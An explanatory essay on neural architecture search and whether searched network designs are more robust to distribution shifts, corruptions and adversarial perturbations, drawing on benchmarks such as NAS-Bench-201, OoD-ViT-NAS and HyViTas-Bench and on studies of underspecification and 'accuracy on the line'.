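# Neural architecture search as a route to robust and reliable deep learning

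## What is neural architecture search, and what would make a network robust?

Neural architecture search (NAS) is an automated procedure that proposes, scores and selects designs for neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. Its architecture specifies how many layers there are, what operation each one performs, and which layers feed into which. For a long time, people designed architectures by hand through trial and error, a process that NAS automates.

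*Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2023), traces neural architecture search (NAS) to the late 1980s. It got little attention until 2017, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le ran a search on 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks and found competitive networks for a standard image task and a standard text task. By the time of the survey, researchers had published over a thousand NAS papers in two years.

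A search usually aims for high accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data, called in-distribution (ID) accuracy. A network with high ID accuracy can still fail when a hospital buys a new camera, or when someone deliberately alters an image to fool it. A search may also be able to select networks that are less prone to these failures.

### Architecture, weights, data and training settings

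Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside its operations, until its outputs match the labels in a set of examples. Someone has to decide everything else beforehand. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) sorts these decisions into architectural ones, such as the number of layers; optimisation settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment; and regularisation settings, which discourage the network from memorising its examples. The trained network also depends on the choice of data and on chance, because training starts from random weights.

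Neural architecture search (NAS) varies a network's architecture. A searched network may be more robust than a hand-designed one because of its architecture, or because it was trained for longer or on more varied data. Separating these explanations requires comparing networks with the same training length and data.

### The three parts of a search

An earlier survey with the same title, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), divides the methods by search space, search strategy and performance estimation, and later surveys mostly use the same division.

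The search space is the set of designs available to a search. Common search spaces contain from a few thousand to more than 10²⁰ designs, according to White and colleagues. A small space of hand-picked choices makes good networks easy to find, but the search is unlikely to produce a surprising one. Most searches reduce the work by fixing the network's outer skeleton and looking only for a small unit, called a cell, which the skeleton repeats many times.

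One such space is small enough to describe in full. Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, use a skeleton with three stacks of five identical cells each, plus some fixed layers at the start, between the stacks and at the end. Inside the cell are four nodes. Each node holds a feature map, a grid of numbers representing the image at that stage of processing. An arrow runs from every node to every later one, which makes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 edges, and each edge carries one of five operations:

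- a 3×3 convolution, a filter that computes each new value from a three-by-three patch of the old ones
- a 1×1 convolution, which does the same from a single position
- 3×3 average pooling, which replaces each value with the mean of its neighbourhood
- a skip connection, which copies the feature map unchanged
- "zeroize", which deletes the edge

A node adds up whatever arrives along its edges. Five choices on each of six edges give 5⁶ = 15,625 designs.

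Many of these designs are equivalent. For example, a cell with a 3×3 convolution on the edge from the first node to the last, and the other five edges deleted, computes one convolution. A cell with that convolution on the edge from the first node to the second, a skip connection from the second to the last, and the other four edges deleted computes the same thing. After removing such duplicates, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, count 6,466 distinct designs.

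Dong and Yang trained every candidate design with the same procedure on three sets of images and published the results, so anyone can look up a design's score instead of training the network. They concede that using the same procedure may put some designs at a disadvantage. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the best design reaches 94.37% test accuracy, against 93.97% for ResNet, a classic hand-made design. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures are 73.51% and 70.86%.

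The search strategy decides which candidates to try. Random search draws candidates at random and keeps the best. The best of 100 draws should lie, in expectation, in the top 1% of the space. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, picks good ones as parents, makes slightly altered copies of them (replacing a convolution with pooling, for instance), trains these offspring and drops older or weaker members. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far. The model predicts how good an untried candidate would be and how uncertain that prediction is, and the search next tries a candidate that looks either promising or informative. Gradient-based search turns the choice of design into a set of continuous numbers and adjusts them gradually.

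Because every design's score was already recorded, Dong and Yang could run several strategies 500 times each. The designs found by random search averaged 93.70% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.92% for an evolutionary method and 93.61% for BOHB, a method built on Bayesian optimisation. These averages differ by only about a third of a percentage point. White and colleagues note that random search does much worse in some large and varied search spaces, so the small difference reflects the space as much as the strategies. Still, any claim that a more sophisticated strategy works well needs a comparison with random search.

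Performance estimation scores each candidate network. The direct way is to train each candidate fully and test it on validation data, examples kept out of training. The computation needed to do this thousands of times was the field's first major obstacle. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) reports that finding a leading image network took 2,000 GPU-days with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method that Zoph and Le had used, and 3,150 GPU-days with evolution. Faster estimates come from training candidates briefly, letting them share weights, or using a zero-cost proxy, a score that needs almost no training.

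Language models have recently taken over some of the human work in this scheme. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model designs a network for a task, then divides it into up to 20 slots with up to eight alternatives each. An ordinary evolutionary search explores the resulting search space. The system beat the published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks, though the headline figures come from one run per task. On the Spherical task, the search reduced the test error of the language model's own design from 45.08% to 38.71%. Because the language model also picks the training recipe, Jeong and colleagues ran separate controls and found that the gains came mainly from the architecture. The scores are ordinary test scores, so they don't show whether the networks are robust.

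### Differentiable search and the supernet

DARTS, the best-known gradient-based method, rests on an optimisation with two levels. Write α for the numbers that describe the architecture and w for the weights. L_train is the loss, a numerical measure of error, on the training data, and L_val is the loss on the validation data. The task is then:

minimise over α: L_val(ŵ(α), α)

where ŵ(α) is the w that minimises L_train(w, α)

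The goal of neural architecture search is to find the architecture with the lowest validation loss once training has found the best weights for it. The inner problem is ordinary training, and the outer problem is the search over architectures.

As it stands, α is a list of yes-or-no choices, and gradient descent, the standard method of improving numbers by small steps downhill, cannot work on those. Liu and colleagues therefore put all the operations on every edge at once and blend their outputs. Each operation o on an edge has its own number α_o, and a function known as softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to one:

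share of o = exp(α_o) / (sum of exp(α) over all operations on that edge)

On an edge with the five operations of NAS-Bench-201, each operation contributes a fifth of the blend when every α is zero. Raising the α of the 3×3 convolution to 1 increases its share to about 0.40 and reduces each of the others to about 0.15. Raising it to 2 increases its share to about 0.65, so the choice of operation can now be adjusted continuously.

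Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training the network to convergence after every small change to α. DARTS instead approximates ŵ(α) with a single training step, w − ξ∇L_train(w, α), where ∇L_train is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights and ξ is the step size. The algorithm alternates between updating α to lower the validation loss and updating w to lower the training loss. When the search ends, it keeps the strongest operations, discards the other operations and the weights, and trains the resulting network from scratch. Liu and colleagues report a test error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10 after a search that took a few GPU-days. An evolutionary search had reached 2.55% in 3,150 GPU-days.

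The blended network is a supernet, one large network that contains all candidates and lets them share weights. In the NAS-Bench-201 cell, for example, a supernet needs only 6 × 5 = 30 operations to cover all 15,625 designs. Some methods use a supernet without gradient-based search. They train it by picking one candidate at random at each step and updating only that candidate's weights, then run an evolutionary or random search that uses the shared weights to test candidates quickly.

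All of this assumes that candidates rank in about the same order with shared weights as they would after separate training. White and colleagues list studies for and against this assumption, and conclude that it is hard to predict when it will hold. Gradient-based search is also unstable. On NAS-Bench-201, DARTS produced cells made only of skip connections.

Robustness could also enter through the outer problem, because the search objective, the quantity used to rank candidates, need not be ordinary validation loss. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2021) point out in *NAS-OoD* that the validation data are usually a random slice of the training data. Ranking candidates by loss on such data rewards ID accuracy and provides no information about anything else.

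### What "robust" can mean

The survey *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026) defines robustness as the ability to stay reliable under many sources of variability. Robustness in this sense is too broad to measure, and experiments test narrower properties.

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a network is trained on and the data it is used on. A network's accuracy on shifted data is called its out-of-distribution (OoD) accuracy. Natural shifts arise without anyone editing the inputs, for example when photographs come from another place or another instrument. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their accuracy was 75.9% on ImageNet's own validation images and 25.9% on ObjectNet, a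 set of pictures showing familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

Researchers create common corruptions by degrading ordinary test images in standard ways, such as adding noise, blur or fog, at set levels of severity. The version for CIFAR-10 has 15 corruptions at five levels each, which makes 75 test sets.

In an adversarial attack, somebody searches for the change to an input that will make the network err, under a limit on the size of the change. The simplest attack that Jung and colleagues use is the fast gradient sign method. For an image x with correct label y, and a network with weights θ and loss J, it computes

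x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction that increases the loss for each pixel value, and the attack moves each value by ε in that direction. With ε = 8/255, no value changes by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which people may not notice. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many smaller steps and stays within the same limit. Other attacks need no gradients and only query the network's outputs. Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unaltered inputs, and adversarial robust accuracy is accuracy on the altered ones. Adversarial robust accuracy depends on the attack and ε, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without both.

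A network can also be unreliable for particular groups. High average accuracy may hide poor accuracy for people with a particular skin type, so testing should compare accuracy across groups. Calibration measures whether a network's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. Neither measure replaces accuracy, because a network can perform equally badly for every group, and one that is often wrong can still be calibrated if its confidence is low enough.

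Success on one kind of robustness is weak evidence for another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) finds that robustness to artificial shifts is at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones. A search that optimises accuracy under simulated fog may therefore find networks that handle simulated fog well but not real fog.

### Comparing candidates

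With more than one objective, there may be no single best network. Suppose network A has 94% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy, B has 92% and 48%, and C has 91% and 45%. B beats C on both counts, so there is no reason to choose C. The choice between A and B depends on how much clean accuracy one would give up for robustness. A and B are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Searches with several objectives usually return a set of such networks and leave the choice to the user. Gambella and colleagues also require every candidate to reach a minimum accuracy, so that a useless classifier cannot be selected for doing well on another objective.

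A second tool, Kendall's τ, measures how closely two rankings of the same candidates agree, such as the ranking by a quick-to-compute score and the ranking after full training. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, four networks make six pairs. If the quick score ranks them A, B, C, D and full training ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings disagree only on the order of B and C, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0.

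Jung and colleagues use τ to compare rankings on clean images with rankings under attack or corruption. Some searches also use τ. MSuNAS, described by Gambella and colleagues, keeps four predictors of accuracy and switches in each round to whichever has the best τ. But τ gives every pair equal weight. If A and B had swapped in the example, τ would still be 0.67, and the search would have picked the wrong winner. This is a practical risk, since Dong and Yang found that the correlation between validation and test accuracy drops sharply among the top candidates.

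### Why selecting an architecture might select for robustness

The argument for using NAS in this way starts from a problem with ordinary training that D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. One network may recognise a cow by its shape and another by the grass under it. If every cow in the data stands on grass, no ID test can tell the two networks apart, and the procedure returns one of them more or less by accident.

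To show that this happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On ImageNet the copies had nearly the same accuracy, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's ID accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images.

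D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in medicine. Two networks for detecting eye disease from retinal photographs had almost the same calibration on the four camera types in their training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth. Ten versions of a network for skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall, although the evidence for this is weak. The variation looked systematic for one skin type (p = 0.03) but was compatible with sampling noise for another, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

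If many solutions fit the data equally well, a network's architecture may affect which one training reaches. For instance, average pooling blurs fine detail, which might push a network towards coarse shapes. A search that scored designs by robustness as well as accuracy could then pick those whose training tends to end in robust solutions. This might not lower in-distribution accuracy, since robust and fragile solutions can score the same on it.

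The evidence from the 50 copies supports only part of this. It shows that ID accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, so a search needs some other signal. But all 50 copies had the same architecture, and the differences between them came from chance, so a design alone does not determine how robust the trained network will be. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, two training runs of the same design would differ by two or three points on average, and a search that trains each candidate once could easily mistake a lucky seed for a good design. Shukla and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the mathematics. The formula for DARTS treats ŵ(α) as one set of weights, although in principle many sets can have equal training loss, and the usual formulation implicitly assumes that training finds the one with the best validation loss.

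Some failures also cannot be fixed by picking among equally accurate networks. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks were informative in that training data, so the network with the best ID accuracy would be expected to use them. A search for accuracy would favour designs that pick up the ink, and the direct remedy is different data.

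The rival view is that robustness comes mostly from data and training, with architecture a minor influence. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* supports this view most directly. It tested whether interventions raised accuracy under shift beyond what a network's ordinary accuracy would predict. Across all the experiments, only training on more diverse data did so for several natural shifts. These results are from 2020 and concern the image classifiers of the time. A year later, Bai and colleagues read other early studies as signs that architectures do differ in how they handle shift, but still called the question open.

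Even large differences between networks can be hard to attribute to either architecture or data. Along with the ResNet-50s, D'Amour and colleagues tested BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million images. BiT scored 55.5% on the pixelated images, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50, and 52.0% on ObjectNet, about twice ResNet-50's score. But BiT had both far more data and a different architecture. To separate their effects, one has to hold data and training fixed and change only the design, which NAS-Bench-201 makes possible for thousands of designs.

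## Does architecture change robustness when training is held fixed?

Jung and colleagues tested the trained networks of NAS-Bench-201, which cover all 6,466 distinct designs, on four adversarial attacks and the 15 common corruptions. Since every network was trained with the same recipe, any difference in robustness must come from the design, how well the recipe suits that design, or chance.

### The same parts, wired differently

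Bigger networks are usually more accurate, so Jung and colleagues also compared 408 networks with the same number of parameters, or weights. In this search space, networks with the same number of weights also have the same number of convolutions of each kind, because pooling, skip connections and "zeroize" have no weights, a 3×3 convolution has nine times as many as a 1×1 convolution, and a cell has only six edges. The 408 networks therefore differ only in where the convolutions sit and what fills the other edges, yet their mean accuracy under attack ranged from about 21% to 40%.

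The best architectures tended to stack their convolutions. In a stacked arrangement, two 3×3 convolutions run one after the other, from the first node to the second and from the second to the last. In a parallel arrangement, both start at the first node, and skip connections carry their outputs to the last. Each output value depends on a 5×5 patch of the cell's input when the convolutions are stacked, but only a 3×3 patch when they are parallel. The larger patch might explain the advantage, though the comparison doesn't identify a cause.

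Luck could explain part of the gap of nearly 20 points, because the best and worst of 408 networks would lie far apart even if the designs were equally good. The 50 identical ResNet-50s that D'Amour and colleagues trained had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated images. If chance alone produced differences of that size, the best and worst of 408 networks would be about 14 points apart on average. This estimate is rough, because pixelated ImageNet photographs are a different test from attacks on small images. The pattern among the best designs is better evidence than the gap, because luck would not depend on how a network is wired.

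Some of the gap may also reflect differences in overall accuracy. A badly wired cell can reduce accuracy on clean images too, and a network that misclassifies an image before an attack will rarely classify it correctly afterwards.

These networks had standard training, which doesn't prepare them for attacks. Someone worried about attacks would use adversarial training, which trains the network on altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. An architecture that helps under standard training may not help under adversarial training. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) provides data to check this, benchmarking the same 6,466 architectures under adversarial training on three image datasets.

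Findings on small images may also not carry over to large ones. *On Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier comparison without adversarial training, found searched networks more robust than hand-designed ones on small datasets and simple tasks, but the hand-designed networks overtook them as the dataset grew or the task became harder. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so the advantage of stacking needs a separate test at higher resolution.

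### Three thousand vision transformers

A similar study at higher resolution concerns vision transformers. Unlike a convolutional network, a vision transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and passes information between patches through an operation called attention. The length of the list is called the embedding dimension, or the network's width. The depth is the number of layers. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and then passes every patch through the layer's own small network. The MLP ratio sets the size of that network relative to the embedding dimension.

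Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, built a benchmark called OoD-ViT-NAS from 3,000 such designs, drawing 1,000 at random from each of three existing supernets (Tiny, Small and Base). They tested the designs on ordinary ImageNet and on eight altered or unusual versions of it. One version contains the common corruptions. Others contain sketches, photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and images repainted in the style of another picture. Another, ImageNet-D, contains about 4,800 AI-generated pictures of familiar objects with odd backgrounds, textures or materials, selected because they proved hard to classify.

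For each supernet and each test set, Ho and colleagues report the range, which is the accuracy of the best of the 1,000 designs minus that of the worst:

| Supernet | Embedding dimension | Range on ordinary ImageNet (points) | Average range on shifted sets (points) | Range on ImageNet-D (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 192–240 | 1.06 | 3.81 | 9.79 |
| Small | 320–448 | 2.25 | 4.86 | 9.65 |
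| Base | 528–624 | 0.56 | 2.74 | 7.99 |

Designs that are almost equally accurate on ordinary images can differ by several points on shifted images, and by up to 11.85 points on the shift where they differ most. We would expect this if architecture helped determine robustness and ordinary accuracy did not determine it.

The ranges also depend on what each search space allows. The widest embedding in the Small space is 40% wider than the narrowest, compared with 25% in Tiny and 18% in Base. The average range on shifted sets is also largest in Small and smallest in Base. Three search spaces are too few to establish a rule, but a search space with little variety will make architecture look unimportant.

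ImageNet-D has the most striking ranges and is the hardest set to interpret. One Small network that Ho and colleagues list as an example classifies between 11% and 16% of the pictures correctly, depending on the kind of alteration. At about 14% accuracy on 4,800 pictures, the choice of pictures gives each score a standard error of about half a point. Across 1,000 networks with independent errors, that alone would produce a range of about three points. The real effect is probably smaller, because all the networks are tested on the same pictures and tend to fail on the same ones. A bigger concern is that a network's size predicts accuracy moderately well on most of the shifted sets but hardly at all on ImageNet-D. The differences there may be real, but nobody has tied them to a design property that a person could use.

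### Why the gap widens with severity

Ho and colleagues looked at the 1,000 Small networks under the common corruptions at each of the five severity levels. The range of accuracy generally widened as the corruption got worse, and they conclude that design matters more under stronger shifts.

Part of this widening may come from the scale on which accuracy is measured. The example network gets 81.5% of clean images right and 47.8% of the most heavily pixelated ones. A second network whose odds of a correct answer were 7% better at every level of pixelation would score 82.5% on clean images, a lead of one point, and 49.5% on the most heavily pixelated ones, a lead of 1.7 points. The gap in percentage points grows even though the advantage in odds stays the same, because accuracies near the top of the scale have less room to differ.

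This hardly matters to a user, since a gain of 1.7 points still means more correct answers than a gain of one point. But it matters for the claim that architecture has a special role under severe shifts, which needs evidence that the gap in odds widens too. ImageNet-D supports that claim better, because at 14% accuracy the same 7% advantage in odds would be worth only about 0.8 points, and the ranges there are far larger than on ordinary images.

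### A range is not a gain

Ho and colleagues compare their ranges with the 1.9-point gain in OoD accuracy from HYPO, a training method meant to learn features that stay the same across different kinds of images. They conclude that the choice of architecture matters as much as the training strategy.

HYPO's 1.9 points are an improvement over methods that people would otherwise use, whereas a range is the distance from the best network to the worst, which nobody would choose. If the accuracies were spread evenly around the middle, the best design would beat a middling one by half the range, which is about 1.9 points in Tiny, 2.4 in Small and 1.4 in Base. Those are respectable gains, but a designer who already has a good network would gain less.

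Ranges also grow with the number of networks. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations on average, and a thousand span about six and a half. Sampling more designs would therefore make architecture look more important even if its effect were the same.

Also, the best design on each shifted set is known only because somebody tested all 1,000 designs on it. A search without data from that set must choose a design some other way, and will usually achieve less than the full gain. The ranges are therefore an upper limit on what selection could achieve in these spaces, and they don't show that architecture affects robustness as much as training does.

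### Is it width or size?

Ho and colleagues correlated each architectural attribute with OoD accuracy and found the strongest correlation for embedding dimension, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.45, compared with 0.19 for depth, 0.09 for the MLP ratio and 0.07 for the number of heads. In the Small space, the accuracies form two clusters. Most networks with an embedding dimension of 320 are in the lower cluster, while those with 384 or 448 tend to be in the upper one.

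However, some attributes varied much more than others. In random draws from the Small space, the standard deviation of the embedding dimension is about 14% of its average, compared with 6% for depth, which can only be 12, 13 or 14. The number of heads and the MLP ratio vary from layer to layer, so high and low values largely cancel out, and a network's average for either has a standard deviation of only 3% to 4%. An attribute that barely varies cannot have much influence on a ranking, so the low figures for depth, heads and MLP ratio are weak evidence about how a much deeper network would behave.

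Ho and colleagues changed the number of heads or the MLP ratio in one layer at a time. Raising the MLP ratio improved OoD accuracy in some layers and reduced it in others, and changing the number of heads had no clear effect. This makes it less likely that averaging hid a strong, consistent effect, at least within these narrow limits.

Increasing the embedding dimension also makes the network larger. At a fixed MLP ratio, the number of weights in each layer's MLP grows with the square of the embedding dimension, so going from 320 to 448 nearly doubles it. Going from 12 layers to 14 adds about a sixth more weights. When Ho and colleagues held depth fixed and kept the average number of heads and MLP ratio nearly constant, the correlation between embedding dimension and OoD accuracy rose to 0.65. But the wider networks in that comparison were also larger, so size was not held fixed.

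Width may matter for OoD accuracy beyond its effect on model size, since embedding dimension has an average correlation of 0.45 with OoD accuracy, compared with 0.36 for the number of parameters. The comparison is rough because embedding dimension takes only three values in each space, which leaves many ties in the ranking.

A better test would spend the same number of extra parameters in different ways. Ho and colleagues come close to this with ViT-B-32, a standard hand-designed vision transformer. They changed one attribute at a time, trained each version on a 100-class part of ImageNet, and tested it on ImageNet-R, a set of renditions of ImageNet objects with altered textures:

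| Change to ViT-B-32 | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 41.58% |
| Embedding dimension from 768 to 840 | 98.6 | 48.28% |
| Heads from 12 to 128 | 87.5 | 43.47% |
| Depth from 12 to 16 | 115.9 | 37.80% |
| MLP size from 3,072 to 3,840 | 101.7 | 42.61% |

Taken at face value, this is strong evidence for width. The wider version beats the one with the larger MLP by more than five points with slightly fewer parameters. It also beats ViT-L-32, a hand-designed network with 305.6 million parameters that scores 44.33%.

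But the 48.28% needs checking before anyone relies on it. Ho and colleagues' published comparison with hand-designed networks lists the same figure for both the widened ViT-B-32 and a widened Swin-T, a different kind of transformer with 49.9 million parameters. Two networks can get the same score to two decimal places, but a copying error would also produce this match. The efficiency figures in both rows are consistent with 48.28%, so recalculating them cannot show which row is wrong, if either is. The ViT result also appears in the one-attribute experiment, along with a description of the training, so the Swin row is more doubtful.

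The size of the effect is also odd. Widening ViT-B-32 by 9% supposedly adds 6.7 points, while the average range over the whole Small space, where width varies by 40%, is 4.86 points. Adding four layers makes the network worse by almost four points. Training on only 100 classes may not suit networks this large, and these differences could partly reflect chance variation between training runs. Repeating the five versions with several random seeds would take little compute by the field's standards and would resolve most of this uncertainty.

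### The explanation from fine detail

Ho and colleagues hypothesize that a wider network learns more from the high-frequency component of images, and that this improves its accuracy on shifted images. The high-frequency component consists of patterns that vary quickly across an image, such as edges and fine texture. The rest of the image consists of patterns that vary slowly, such as broad areas of light and dark.

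To test this, they converted ImageNet-R images into frequencies, removed the low ones within a chosen radius, and turned the rest back into images. They used four radii, with larger ones removing more of the image. They then ran 1,000 networks, none trained on such images, on the filtered versions. Networks with a larger embedding dimension did better at every radius, but increasing the other attributes did not help.

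This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't rule out another explanation. Removing the low frequencies from images is itself a severe distribution shift, and wider networks may handle it better only because larger networks are better at most things. A more telling comparison would match wide and narrow networks on their accuracy on unfiltered ImageNet-R and check whether the wide ones still do better on the filtered images. Another test would be whether width helps less when a corruption such as blur has removed the fine detail, as the hypothesis predicts.

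### Shared weights and separate training

All 3,000 networks in OoD-ViT-NAS inherited their weights from a supernet instead of being trained individually, to save compute. Ho and colleagues report that the whole benchmark took about 3,900 GPU-hours, which would not have been enough to train thousands of transformers on ImageNet. They cite earlier work in which networks with inherited weights did as well as separately trained ones, or better.

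The claims about architecture require the networks to be ranked correctly, which good average performance doesn't guarantee. A narrow network in such a supernet shares some weights with a wide one. If the shared weights suit some widths better than others, the benchmark will record a difference in robustness that separate training might remove. The two clusters in the Small space could reflect the designs themselves or shared weights that suit the narrowest width poorly. Training a second supernet from a different random start would help distinguish these explanations. The 1,000 networks from each space come from a single training run with three widths, so they provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent networks would.

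In *A CNN-ViT Hybrid Architecture Search Benchmark on a Large-Scale Dataset*, Robbiano, Pistilli and Averta (2025) make a similar criticism of OoD-ViT-NAS and avoid the problem by brute force. Their benchmark, HyViTas-Bench, covers networks with two convolutional stages followed by two attention stages. The networks vary in the output size of each stage and, for each pair of stages, in the size of the convolution filters and how far each block widens internally. These eight choices have three options each, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 designs.

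The researchers trained every design three times, from different random starts, on 523,901 images from 500 ImageNet classes. Training and testing took about 338,000 GPU-hours. They tested the networks on sketches, restyled images and images with common corruptions, all from the same 500 classes.

On ordinary images, the designs differ by more than chance would explain. Most score between 60% and 74%, while three runs of the same design typically have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. If all 6,561 designs were equally good, that much variation would spread their three-run averages over only about one point. The best design scores 73.66% with 2.9 million parameters, while the largest has 4 million, so size alone does not determine the score.

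A small group of designs scores only 40% to 47%. Robbiano and colleagues trace this to a first stage with the smallest output, the smallest filters and no internal widening, which probably acts as a bottleneck. Designs with this first stage were also often the ones whose training varied most from run to run or failed altogether. A narrow early layer therefore hurts here too. This loosely matches the finding about embedding dimension, although the result here concerns ordinary accuracy.

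Like OoD-ViT-NAS, HyViTas-Bench finds that the best design on each set of shifted images differs from the best on ordinary images, and that the ranking of designs on ordinary images is almost unrelated to their ranking under the most severe corruptions (τ = 0.09). Random variation between runs could produce such a weak correlation even if architecture had no effect. But the number of parameters still correlates with accuracy on heavily corrupted and restyled images, and random variation would not produce that correlation. At least part of the difference in robustness therefore comes from the designs, and at least part of that comes from their size.

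The size of the rest depends on how much three training runs of the same design differ under distribution shift. The figure of 0.2 points is for ordinary images and may be far too low for corrupted ones, since D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s varied much more on pixelated images than on ordinary images. Robbiano and colleagues have released the weights of all their trained networks, so anyone can measure this variation for each design without training more networks.

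## Does a search for ordinary accuracy also find robust networks?

If more accurate networks were also more robust, a search could keep ordinary accuracy as its objective, without collecting shifted images or attacking every candidate. The evidence that accuracy predicts robustness is good when networks differ a lot in accuracy. It is much weaker for the small differences between good candidates, and weaker still for robustness to attacks.

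### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each one's ID accuracy against its OoD accuracy. On many shifts the points fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(OoD accuracy) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset

Φ⁻¹, the probit function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With a slope of 0.7 and no offset, a model with 90% ID accuracy would have 81.5% OoD accuracy, and one with 95% would have 87.5%.

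The fit was often very tight. R², the share of the variation that a line accounts for, was 0.995 across 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, and 0.984 across 162 models on satellite images from later years than the training data. Training a model for longer, changing its size or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues conclude that, on such shifts, the model with the best ID accuracy is also the best choice for shifted data. They also suggest that changing the architecture may not change the gap between ID and OoD accuracy.

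They offer a simple mathematical model of why a line might appear. Two classes form two round clouds of points in d dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and moves the centres in a random direction. When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses, so this movement barely affects its accuracy. The two multiplications affect every classifier in the same way, which gives a line with slope α/γ. Deviations from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

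The argument requires that the direction of the shift doesn't depend on the classifier. An attacker chooses the direction based on the classifier, so the model gives no reason to expect a linear relationship between clean accuracy and adversarial robustness. Classifiers with similar clean accuracy can in fact differ widely under attack.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found exceptions among ordinary shifts too. In Camelyon17, networks must detect tumours in tissue images, and the test images come from a hospital that contributed no training data. Networks with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained after averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations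 between pixels as the images, as the mathematical model predicts.

On some data the relationship reverses. Suppose cows usually stand on grass in the training data and on sand in the new data, while camels do the opposite. A network that relies more on the background will have higher ID accuracy and lower OoD accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals on Camelyon17. They retrained only the last layer of each of ten trained networks, for one to ten passes through the data and with ten random seeds. For nearly every network, the versions with slightly higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OoD accuracy. The pattern became clearer when they trained the last layers to rely on different features from one another. It disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions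 with ten passes, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They also found reversals to varying extents on four of five other datasets.

Teney and colleagues show that choosing by ID accuracy can reject the most robust network available, but they varied the training, not the architecture, so their results don't show that an architecture search would run into the same trade-off. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify another way the trade-off can arise. Noisy training data combined with many nuisance features, which carry no real information about the label, can be enough to make the correlation negative.

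*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) gives a more extreme recent example from text classification. It tests a small language model on a widely used collection of real and fake news, and reports F1, which combines the share of flagged articles that are truly positive with the share of positives that the model flags. Over five seeds, F1 averaged 0.9999 on validation articles but 0.26 on test articles about topics absent from training. Much of the loss came from a badly placed cut-off between "real" and "fake", since the best cut-off chosen with hindsight would have given 0.80. But a simple linear model also ranked the articles better than the language model (average precision 0.95 against 0.86). The language model had learned clues to where the articles came from, and had learned them more thoroughly than the linear model. A search that ranked candidates by validation score would not have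 detected this problem.

### A trend across very different networks

In OoD-ViT-NAS, the benchmark of 3,000 vision transformers, Ho and colleagues found that rankings by ID and OoD accuracy agreed only loosely. The exception was ImageNet-P, whose images differ only slightly from the originals. One network classified 81.5% of ordinary images correctly, 79.0% of the ImageNet-P images with noise, and 33.0% of the sketches. Because accuracy drops so little on ImageNet-P, testing on it measures nearly the same thing as testing on ordinary images.

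They also examined the networks an ordinary search would aim for. They divided the 1,000 networks from the Small space into 30 size intervals and picked the one with the best ID accuracy in each. These networks were approximately Pareto-optimal for ID accuracy and size, but generally suboptimal on shifted images.

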